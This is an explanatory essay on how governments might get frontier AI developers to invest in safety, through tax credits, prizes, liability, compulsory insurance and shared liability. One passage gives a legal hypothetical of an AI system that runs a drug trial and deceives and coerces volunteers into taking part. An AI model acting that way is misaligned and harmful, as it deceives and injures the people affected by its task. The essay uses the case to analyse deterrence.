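# Government-designed selective incentives for AI safety contributions

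## What a selective incentive is and why AI safety may need one

A selective incentive is a reward that goes only to those who contribute to a shared good, or a penalty that falls only on those who do not. Governments often use both, as with research tax credits and fines for driving uninsured. In artificial intelligence, the likely recipients are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A government would want safety effort from them, meaning the money, staff time and compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) a developer spends, or the delay it accepts, to lower the risk its models pose to others. In return, the government could offer cash, computing time, public contracts, protection from lawsuits, lighter supervision or public recognition. Whether AI safety needs any of these incentives depends on an older question in economics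 about why people who all want the same thing so often fail to contribute to it.

### Why a shared interest does not produce contributions

The term "selective incentive" comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member is rational and agrees about the goal. Social scientists of his day often assumed that it would, much as a person acts on a personal interest.

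A common goal, once reached, is a public good, meaning a benefit that the group cannot withhold from any member, including those who did not contribute. Each member therefore weighs the burden of contributing only against the extra benefit they would get from their own contribution, since they receive whatever the others provide anyway. Each does best by enjoying the good and leaving others to provide it, which is called free-riding. If enough members reason this way, the group produces none of the good, or less than all of them want.

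Olson compared this with a competitive market. Every wheat farmer wants a high price for wheat, but each pushes the price down by selling as much as is profitable. A farmer who cut output alone would lose sales and still get the low price. His other example was the state. Citizens have patriotism, a common culture and an obvious need for courts and police, yet no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

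Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that reaches one member, and C the cost. A member acting alone will provide the good only if F × V is greater than C. The group would benefit from more of the good until the last unit's full value equals its cost, but the member stops earlier, when F times that value equals the cost. Groups that do provide the good therefore tend to provide too little. The member with the largest F bears most of the burden, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

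A selective incentive gets around this by tying a private benefit to contributing. One of his cases was the American Medical Association of the 1960s. Its lobbying helped every doctor, member or not, so it gave no doctor a reason to join. But the medical societies also published journals that doctors needed and helped defend members in malpractice suits, and they could deny the legal help to nonmembers. One doctor who lost his membership after founding a cooperative hospital also lost his colleagues' testimony and his insurance.

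### A worked example with ten developers

In an illustrative example, ten developers can each adopt a safety measure that costs the adopter 10 and is worth 3 to each of the ten, including the adopter. If all ten adopt it, each receives 30 at a cost of 10, a net gain of 20. If none adopt it, each gains nothing. But whatever the other nine do, a developer that adopts is 7 worse off than if it had not, because it bears a cost of 10 for an extra benefit of 3. A developer gains the most, 27, when the other nine adopt and it does not.

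A reward of 7 to each adopter closes the gap. The general condition is that a firm contributes when its own share of the benefit plus the selective reward is at least its cost:

own share of benefit + selective reward ≥ cost (here, 3 + 7 ≥ 10)

A reward of exactly 7 leaves the firm indifferent, so a real scheme would pay slightly more. In a group of thousands, each member's own share of the benefit is close to nothing, so the reward has to cover nearly the whole cost.

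A fine of 7 for not adopting, or a reward of 4 combined with a fine of 3, would change the firm's choice just as well. In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver (1980) proved that rewards and penalties are equivalent for the recipient but not for the supplier, who pays rewards to contributors and applies penalties to holdouts. If all ten developers adopt, the rewards cost 70, while the fines require only monitoring for violations. At equal cost per recipient, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half of the group needs to act, and penalties are cheaper when more than half does. Oliver also noted that punished members often turn hostile, which is a problem when the same parties must keep cooperating.

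### Is ten a large group?

Group size matters in Olson's theory for three reasons. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, any one member or small set of members is less likely to gain enough to justify bearing the cost, and organizing everyone costs more. If the group's gain stays at 30 and the cost at 10, two equal developers would each gain 15 and adopt without any prompting. With four, each would gain 7.5, which is 2.5 less than the cost. With a hundred, each would gain 0.3.

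Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would provide the good alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. Latent groups do nothing without selective incentives. Ten developers fall into his "intermediate" class, where no member will provide the good alone but members can notice and react to each other's conduct. He considered the outcome for such groups indeterminate. Unequal benefits would make adoption more likely, since a developer that stood to receive 35 percent of the benefit of 30 would gain 10.5 and adopt by itself. Secrecy would make cooperation less likely, because members cannot react to contributions they do not see, and much safety effort is hard to observe from outside.

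Group size also may not work against safety in quite this way. If one developer publishes a testing method, an eleventh developer can use it without taking anything from the other ten, so each still gains 3 and the method is now worth 33 to the group. The shrinking-fraction argument holds only when members divide a benefit among themselves. Oliver, summarizing the critics who reworked the theory in the 1970s, reported that the chance of collective action can rise, fall or stay the same as a group grows, depending on how costs and benefits change.

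People also differ from the members in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes how the wish for a good reputation pushes people toward contributing, though this weakens as groups grow. It also describes people's dislike of being the "sucker" on whom others ride free, which can stop them from making a contribution that would otherwise have been worth making.

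So the theory gives good reason to expect that frontier developers will put less effort into safety than they would jointly choose, but it does not prove that they will neglect safety or establish how large the shortfall will be. The stronger case for government action rests on the benefit to the general public. The 30 in the example includes only the ten developers' gains. If the measure also lowers the chance of a disaster that would hit the public, billions of people benefit, but none of them has a reason to send a developer money. They are an extreme case of a latent group, and a government can act in their place.

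### Which safety work is a public good

Safety effort is a mixture, and the proportions decide how much reward it needs.

Published safety methods are close to public goods, because once a developer releases a technique for detecting dangerous behavior in a model, its rivals can use it too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that such research has large spillovers and fixed upfront costs, which together make up the standard argument for public research grants. Training data can also resemble a public good. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, argues that developers have an incentive to free-ride on one another's collection of "safety-enhancing" data, because a firm that spends time collecting it may lose market share to one that does not. The paper says this depends on how customers respond to safer products, which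 it treats as an open question.

Lower catastrophic risk is an even purer public good, since no developer can sell it to some people and withhold it from their neighbors. Contributing to it may partly involve restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between giving up resources to produce something and refraining from conduct that does harm when many engage in it. Both can create a free-rider problem. A developer that delays a release until tests are complete contributes in the second way and loses sales as a result.

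Reliability is different, because customers pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells AI model access to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI model misbehaves, so they will pay higher access fees for a safer one, and the provider earns a return on safety with no government involved. In this setting, competition among the buying firms generally raises safety investment further. This is a theoretical result for identical firms, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an actual market. The private return comes from reducing harm to the paying customer. A bank, for example, will pay for a model that makes fewer errors in loan files, but has much less reason to pay for one that is harder to misuse against strangers.

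### Paying for what would have happened anyway

This mixture makes rewards expensive. If six of the ten developers in the earlier example have customers who would pay at least 7 more for a product with the safety measure, those six will adopt it without a reward and the other four will not. The government cannot tell the two groups apart, so it offers 7 to every adopter. All ten adopt, and the government pays 70 for four extra contributions, or 17.5 each.

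Additionality is the part of the rewarded activity that would not have happened without the reward, here four adoptions out of ten. A government that counted all adopters would report ten. Oliver wrote more generally that anyone offering an incentive must weigh how much it changes others' behavior, and then how much that change affects the result.

A reward can be worthwhile even when additionality is low. Four extra adoptions are worth 120 to the group, more than the 70 spent. A payer that could identify those four firms would have spent only 28. The 42 that went to the other six is a transfer rather than a loss, but taxpayers could have used it elsewhere. The return also drops quickly as additionality falls. If eight of the ten would have adopted anyway, the 70 buys two extra contributions at 35 each, more than the 30 that each is worth to the developers. The scheme would then need benefits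 to the wider public to justify it.

### The tools

The tools differ in how far a government can pick its recipients, and in who ends up with the bill.

| Tool | What the contributor receives | Who pays | What the giver must observe | Can the giver withhold it from others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | A lower tax bill | Taxpayers | Spending that meets the legal definition of safety work | Yes, though every firm that qualifies can claim it |
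| Grant or prize | Money before the work (grant) or after a result (prize) | Taxpayers | A credible plan, or a finished result | Yes for the money; no for findings once published |
| Public compute | Free or cheap time on state-funded machines | Taxpayers | Who uses the machines, and for what | Yes, by allocating access |
| Purchasing preference | A government contract, or better odds of one | Taxpayers, through any higher price | Whether the product or supplier meets the terms | Yes, but only firms that want government business will care |
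| Liability protection | Lower damages, or none, after harm occurs | Injured people, who recover less | Whether the developer met the conditions beforehand | Yes, if courts can check those conditions |
| Insurance pricing | A lower premium | The insurer, which expects fewer claims | The policyholder's own risk or loss record | Yes, if the insurer can tell safe firms from unsafe ones |
| Regulatory relief | Fewer inspections, lighter duties or faster approval | The public, if harm slips through | A record that justifies less supervision | Yes, provided other firms still face the full duties |
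| Recognition | An award, a label or a place on a public list | The agency that runs it | Whatever the label certifies | Yes, but it loses value as more firms earn it |
| Membership benefits | Shared warnings, testing help, a voice in standards | Members' dues or the sponsoring agency | Membership, and whether members meet its duties | Partly, since information leaks |

A tax credit must go to every firm that meets the definition, so the six will receive it along with the four. A grant-maker can at least try to find the four. Prizes are paid for results, so no one has to judge plans. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests reward programs worth millions or even billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs, aimed at making progress in safety as lucrative as progress in capability.

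Developers can use the same public compute to make models safer or more powerful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who compete on performance and finds that cheaper compute can raise or lower overall safety, depending on whether safety or performance grows faster with added compute and on who gets the discount. Even subsidizing the somewhat more safety-conscious competitor can often do harm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends oversight even for academic and nonprofit users of subsidized compute, because poorly supervised science funding has paid for dangerous research before.

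*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes an incentive that works without any private reward. It recommends that the government match developers' contributions to shared safety research using quadratic finance, a formula under which the match rises steeply with the number of contributors. In the standard version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual gifts. If nine developers give 1 each, the project receives 81, and a tenth gift of 1 adds 19, bringing the total to 100. Matching raises the first term of the contribution condition, the firm's own share of the benefit, and leaves the selective reward at zero. Developers that give nothing still benefit from the research, but this may matter less because matching makes it cheaper to contribute.

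### Who pays for the incentive

Someone has to fund and run all of these schemes, which raises the original free-rider problem again. Olson pointed out that an organization that only lobbies for a public good has nothing private to hand out, so it has to get its rewards from some other business or hold the power to compel. The ten developers could set up a fund that pays 7 to each adopter, but each would prefer that the other nine fill it. In Oliver's analysis, using a selective incentive is itself a contribution to a public good, so it is open to the same free-riding.

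A government can break this regress for firms because it can tax rather than depend on voluntary contributions, and it already controls contracts, court rules and inspections that firms care about. It still has to pay for administration and monitoring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes enforcement by penalties as exchanging one free-rider problem for a more tolerable one, because monitoring uses resources that would be saved if everyone contributed willingly. States also gain from one another's restraint in AI, but no body can readily break the regress for them, because none has a comparable power to tax them or compel them to contribute.

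## The case for rewarding AI safety instead of requiring it

The rewards-first view holds that governments should, at least for now, reward AI developers for safety effort, even though they could use fines and bans instead. Its main advocate is Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) gives that name to a set of tax credits, purchasing preferences and honors that would reward safety. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) develop the tax incentives.

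### Why start with rewards

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI developers capture immense rewards from powerful models, while the public bears the gravest risks: systemic failures, malicious use and loss of human control. They estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety.

The standard remedy is to make developers bear those risks through rules, fines or lawsuits. The authors think this option is largely unavailable in the United States. Policymakers there see AI as a race with China, and they expect such measures to hold back only American firms.

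A tax credit avoids the objection because it leaves an American developer no worse off against foreign rivals than before. A fine on unsafe development narrows the gap in profitability between capability and safety research by making capability research less profitable, whereas a credit makes safety research more profitable and leaves the return on capability research unchanged. Arbel adds that senators can vote for a credit without defending restrictions on US companies, and that this advantage grows as the race intensifies.

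### Financing and allocation

Arbel argues that a credit for AI safety work would influence frontier developers even though they are rich. He distinguishes a financing problem, where a firm cannot afford the work, from an allocation problem, where it can afford the work but spends the money elsewhere. His precedent is the US tax credit for "orphan" drugs, which treat rare diseases. That credit went to drug companies that already had plenty of money, and Arbel argues that it changed where they spent their next dollar. An AI safety credit would likewise influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

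In a hypothetical example, a developer can afford either of two $100 million projects but has only one spare cluster to run them on. The capability project is worth $120 million to the firm, a gain of $20 million. The safety project is worth $100 million, a gain of zero, so the firm uses the cluster for capability. A 25 percent credit cuts the cost of the safety project to $75 million. That project now gains the firm $25 million, so the firm uses the cluster for safety instead.

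But if the capability project were worth $160 million, the credit would have to exceed 60 percent to change the decision. The credit's effect therefore depends on how many funding decisions are close. Spending totals don't show this, because a firm could spend a hundred times more on capability than on safety and still be nearly indifferent about which to fund next.

Arbel's own example complicates this point. OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the compute it had secured to a safety team and, by his account, later left the team with 1 to 2 percent. This is good evidence of an allocation problem, since the company had the compute. But it also suggests that OpenAI valued other uses of the compute highly enough to break a public promise, so a modest discount might not have changed its decision.

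The credit may also slow development, despite Arbel's claim that these tools do not. If it leads a firm to move a cluster from capability research to safety, capability research slows unless the firm buys another cluster. The firm does choose this and the government compensates it, which is a political advantage over a mandate.

### Finding out what to require

Arbel sees rewards as a substitute for rules that Congress will not pass, but he also argues that even a willing legislature would struggle to write good ones, because researchers still do not know how to make today's models safe. Some requirements are easy to name, such as a ban on releasing models that can help people build chemical or biological weapons. For much of the rest, he says, AI lacks an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo made standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars.

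Rewards would pay for research and testing tools that a later law could draw on. They could also affect negligence cases before any such law exists. Courts judge negligence by asking whether someone took reasonable care, and practices that spread among rewarded firms could become the standard courts apply to other firms.

He also expects rewards to strengthen the people inside AI companies who already push for safety, who would in turn strengthen habits that regulators cannot observe. He cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to instill safety norms before regulators codified them. This example is weaker than it sounds because a federal agency already licensed and inspected every member.

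Others share parts of this reasoning. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that government should avoid overregulating now while it builds the capacity to regulate competently later. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply the allocation idea to a possible emergency. If AI systems that automate AI research cross a danger threshold, they recommend that government give companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into work that makes further automation safer or spreads existing AI faster.

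### What the authors would offer

The central tool is a tax credit for safety research. A second credit would go to buyers. A business that chose a certified AI service might get a tax credit worth 10 percent of its bill. Arbel likes the buyer credit because it reaches foreign developers who want American customers, much as US energy-efficiency incentives led Korean appliance makers to redesign their products.

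An "AI Safety Charter" would give leading firms priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, government data for safety research and simpler regulatory compliance. Patent holders would have to license safety inventions to rivals at modest, non-discriminatory rates, so that inventors earn something while the methods spread.

Arbel would also create a public leaderboard for AI safety and a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year, modeled on the Baldrige Award for quality management. He says firms cannot reliably fake prestige. But he also reports that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer might climb the leaderboard just by building a more capable model.

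Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed the most concrete version of the research credit. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) describes a 25 percent credit that would lapse after ten years. Claimants would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives ARI's example of a developer with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying research. Haykel treats a quarter of that research spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the 21 percent federal corporate rate, the exemption saves the firm $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of its research spending. A true credit would take the full $10 million off its tax bill.

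The baseline rule also limits the subsidy less than it appears to, because Haykel applies the 25 percent to all $40 million, not just to the increase. If the firm had spent $39 million the year before, a true credit would cost taxpayers $10 million for $1 million of extra research. Paying 25 percent of the increase alone would cost $250,000, but it would give the firm much less reason to do the extra research.

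These proposals are not quite "rewards only." The patent plan compels firms to license, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also penalize unsafe developers by recapturing their tax benefits and spending the money on public safety work. This penalty is oddly aimed, since it threatens careful firms that claim the credit but not a reckless firm that never claimed it and so has nothing to give back.

The abstract of Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), included "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance". The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, describes these as surcharges for preventable safety risks as well as recapture. He reports that Eyal and Arbel accepted that companies might lobby against the penalties or move abroad to escape them. The published article's abstract mentions recapture but no surcharges. Arbel does not think rewards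 are sufficient. In an essay listed in AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel*, he favors giving government the power to pause AI.

### Whether mandates are out of reach

The view responds to American politics in 2025. In July, the White House published an AI Action Plan that framed policy as a race and called for removing barriers to innovation. In December, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025), with the stated aim of promoting US dominance in AI. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

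Republican states came under pressure too. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Even so, mandates faced fewer obstacles than this suggests. California enacted a frontier AI safety law in 2025. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the industry had asked him to veto it.

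Federal politics has also shifted since Arbel's essay appeared in April 2026. In July, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill covering developers of the largest models. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers heavily influenced their vote. The Democratic sponsor is now rewriting the bill so that it would not override stricter state laws.

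Some of the pressure for mandates comes from inside the industry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models. This call from the head of a leading American developer weakens the argument that mandates would cripple such companies.

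None of this is law yet. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. At the start of December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the incoming majorities fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Political feasibility is still an argument for incentives in Washington, though a weaker one than it was in April.

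The case for rewards also assumes that they are easy to pass, which the record so far does not support. In March 2025 ARI tried to get its proposed tax credit into that year's budget bill. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) described financial incentives as easier for lawmakers to accept than rules, since Republicans had almost no interest in new regulation. Congress passed the bill in July without the credit.

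Tax breaks for AI companies have critics among libertarians and on the left. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, wants to start by "nixing all the subsidies". On the left, the AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* calls for ending federal tax breaks for data center infrastructure. Both criticisms are about data centers, not safety research, but a safety credit would go to some of the same companies.

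### Do rewards foreclose nothing?

Arbel argues that his measures have little downside because they are cheap, fit with every other strategy and "foreclose nothing". This is true only if rewards leave legislators as able and willing to regulate later as they would otherwise have been.

Companies can cite a certificate or a medal as proof that no law is necessary. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) borrows a distinction from research on file-sharing software, between technologies that help firms avoid existing rules and technologies that help them secure favorable new ones. It catalogs ways in which tools presented as AI safety measures can serve either purpose. No AI safety credit is in force, so there is no direct evidence of how often citing such rewards sways legislators.

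A more immediate problem with the charter is that streamlined compliance promises firms lighter duties. A government that later wanted stricter duties would have to take this benefit away from the firms it had certified as the most careful, and they would presumably object.

Poorly targeted money could also do harm, as the compute subsidies discussed in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* often do. Even a tax credit that rewards only safety spending, which looks safer than subsidizing compute, could help a firm train a bigger model. If the firm would have done the safety research anyway, it can spend the credit on training.

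So the premise is reasonable for a credit that funds mostly new research, doesn't promise lighter rules, and expires unless Congress renews it. ARI's ten-year limit helps meet the expiration condition. The charter, as Arbel describes it, does promise lighter rules.

### Is a modest reward worth gaming?

Arbel says the most serious objection to subsidies is that safety research is hard to tell from capability research. He says *Racing to Safety* includes audit and attestation mechanisms to address this. He also thinks developers are unlikely to divert the money to capability research. In his view, they already have enough incentive to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies would be "economically irrational", especially with their reputations at stake.

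A developer can also game the incentive simply by relabeling, which means reporting existing or unrelated work under the heading that earns the reward. In the earlier example, the firm gained $25 million by moving the cluster to safety research. If it runs the capability project and claims the credit anyway, it pays $75 million for something worth $120 million and gains $45 million. Relabeling therefore earns it $20 million more than actually moving the cluster, minus the cost of the paperwork. Making the credit smaller does not help much, because a credit too small to be worth claiming falsely is also too small to persuade the firm to move the cluster.

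Honest reporting wins only if the expected loss from a false claim exceeds that $20 million:

chance of detection × total loss if caught > extra gain from relabeling

If auditors catch one false claim in ten, getting caught has to cost the firm more than $200 million, eight times the $25 million credit, to deter false claims. Repaying the credit covers an eighth of that, so fines and lost reputation would have to make up the rest. Reputation is a weak deterrent here because US law keeps corporate tax returns confidential, though ARI's publication rule would at least give outsiders something to check.

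Broad definitions make relabeling easier. ARI's eight qualifying fields include data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", both of which a company might work on just to improve its products. Narotzki reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also start with broad but verifiable categories and refine them as the field matures, because they think waiting for perfect measures would favor capability work. He says they concede that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge AI claims, which would keep the chance of detecting relabeling low while the definitions are loosest.

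## The case for making developers pay for the risks they create

A second view holds that developers should pay for the risks they create. Courts would set the price through damages, and insurers would collect it in advance through premiums. Much of this view's appeal is that liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, depends on results. A tax credit rewards safety spending, so the government has to check that the money really went to safety work. Under liability, a developer that relabels product research as safety work still pays in full when its model injures someone.

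Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is a leading advocate of this approach. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues for lawsuits over a tax on risk. A government can tax carbon dioxide because each ton adds a roughly known amount to climate risk, but nobody can say how much risk a given decision at an AI company adds. Harm from AI, however, should be easier to trace to a particular company than harm from climate change.

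### How expected damages induce care

In the standard economic model, a firm chooses its precautions to minimize the sum of two costs:

cost of precautions + chance of harm × damages

Suppose a product has a 5 percent chance of causing $200 million of harm, so the firm expects to pay $10 million. Testing that costs $4 million would cut the chance to 2 percent and save $6 million in expected damages, so the firm does it. A second round of testing would cost $3 million and cut the chance to 1 percent, saving only $2 million, so the firm stops, which is also best for society. No regulator has to know which tests work, provided that the firm is rational and well informed and the courts make it pay for all the harm.

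Under current US law, developers often would not have to pay for the harm they cause. In most cases an injured person has to prove negligence. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a car accident the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

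Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply it to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for better precautions when the standard ones are inadequate. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that under negligence law, a company may avoid studying its models' dangers because the records could help a plaintiff. Strict liability might remove that incentive. But the paper also notes that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, so the change would probably need legislation.

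### Why the model fails for catastrophes

A firm is judgment-proof if the damages it could owe exceed its assets. The excess does not deter the firm, because the firm could never pay it.

Suppose a firm with $50 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $0.5 billion because it can lose no more than its assets. A safety program that halves the chance is worth $5 billion to society but only $0.25 billion to the firm, so the firm will not fund it if it costs $2 billion. The firm has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. Cutting the harm to $500 billion at the same 1 percent chance would also be worth $5 billion to society but nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt either way.

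Harm on this scale has happened outside AI. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on how much they owe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout considered whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most insurance he thinks any company can buy. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, but many startups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise more money from their investors. The leading startups have become far more valuable since he collected his figures in 2025, so fewer of them would fall short now. Even the four giants could not have paid $1 trillion, since he put their net assets in the hundreds of billions.

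Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that developers' inability to pay for all the harm they might cause distorts their incentives less than the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the damage that one company's accident would do to the whole industry's reputation. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. If he is right, higher premiums may not change their behavior much either, and insurers would have to influence them by refusing cover or attaching conditions to it.

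### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against damages it would never pay, so the advocates want to make insurance compulsory. An insurer with its own money at risk also has reason to be more cautious than the developer. Van der Merwe and his coauthors worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the danger. Liability still has to come first, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticized a California report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs.

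Trout's proposal would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each policy would have to provide at least about $2 billion in coverage. It could not exclude chemical, biological or nuclear harm or the failure of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies often exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to challenge the parent's judgment.

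Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at an annual price of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and would threaten to force insurance companies into a joint pool if the developers did not. A mutual would return any surplus to its members, could borrow their engineers, and would have a direct interest in funding safety research they could all use.

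Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain from wider demand for such cover. He states that the company did not fund the research.

In the earlier example, $2 billion of cover would add little to the firm's incentive to reduce risk, because it raises the sum at stake only from $50 billion to $52 billion. Even if the premium tracked the risk perfectly, halving the risk would be worth $260 million to the firm instead of $250 million. Trout's case rests on what a specialized insurer would do with its expertise and its power to refuse cover, and he acknowledges that insurers in other industries have a mixed record.

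Larger sums would have to come from elsewhere. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on their risk. A fee equal to the full expected harm would cost the firm in the example $10 billion. Halving the risk would cut the fee by $5 billion, so the firm would have reason to spend $2 billion on doing so.

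This closes the gap because the firm pays before the disaster, but it depends heavily on the risk estimate. Trout would survey experts, including some at the insured companies, and use a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. A firm that persuaded the experts that its risk was 0.5 percent, when it was 1 percent, would save the same $5 billion without running the safety program.

The advocates disagree about whether to cap liability. Trout favors a cap because it keeps premiums down, and he thinks that if the cap is high enough, raising it further would make developers only slightly more careful. Weil opposes a cap. He argues that the cap on nuclear operators' liability makes sense as a way to compensate victims, but that AI developers should bear the risk of extreme outcomes. With a $20 billion cap, the firm in the example would gain $100 million from halving its risk, instead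 of $250 million.

### Making developers answer for one another

Friedman, then a law student, proposed "shared residual liability". If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. He models this on state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of one that has failed.

Suppose ten developers each have $50 billion and one of them is the firm in the example. If it causes the catastrophe, it pays $50 billion and the other nine together pay up to $450 billion. Halving its risk still saves the firm only $0.25 billion, but now also saves each of the other nine $0.25 billion. The ten together save $2.5 billion from a program that costs $2 billion. The other nine therefore have a reason to press the firm to run the program, or to help pay for it themselves.

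Friedman expects developers to respond with safety agreements, outside audits and mutual insurance that charges riskier members more. Developers would also have a reason to give safety tools to rivals, since a rival's accident could now cost them money. He suggests an explicit exemption so that competitors could cooperate without risking antitrust liability.

The other nine companies could free-ride on one another's policing, and all of them compete with the firm they would have to inspect. Ten companies may be few enough to solve this by agreement, but Friedman gives no evidence that they would. His formula for dividing the bill is also crude, because it might use computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure a developer's size better than how careful it is.

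Sharing losses can create moral hazard, where firms take less care because others bear part of the cost. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible firm exhaust its own assets first. In the example, that firm still loses all $50 billion, so its incentive to take care is no weaker than before. He hesitates to apply this rule in every case, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough or might sell its technology to someone less scrupulous. A harder problem is that firms may not believe the threat of full payment, since it would bankrupt all ten companies and a government might not be willing to destroy its AI industry right after a disaster.

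### Charging for near misses

Weil would address judgment-proofness by making developers pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it struggles to find volunteers, deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each victim would also receive $20 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter rather than compensate.

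This sum is right only if every deployment that carries the risk ends in a lawsuit like this one. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to deter equally well. Weil recognizes the general problem. He says that with 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with ten, they can cover only ten times that sum. The firm with $50 billion could pay the necessary awards for a $1,000 billion catastrophe only if there were at least 20 warning shots for each such catastrophe.

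The legal obstacles are serious. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts resist awards many times larger than the actual harm. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the harm. He argues that state courts have the power to relax these rules and that legislatures could do it faster.

Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots without making a catastrophe less likely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes this and suggests that awards should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger risk. Developers would then pay most for failures whose prevention also helps prevent a catastrophe. But courts would have to estimate how strong that tie is, as well as the size of the risk. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after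 seeing how a particular system failed.

### Objections

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to sue, or no working court. Near-miss damages and advance fees both address this by charging developers before such a catastrophe happens. Trout adds that precautions against large but survivable disasters should also reduce the risk of extinction, insofar as they share causes. None of this helps if the first serious failure comes without warning and the advance estimates missed it. Weil accepts that if warning shots prove unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

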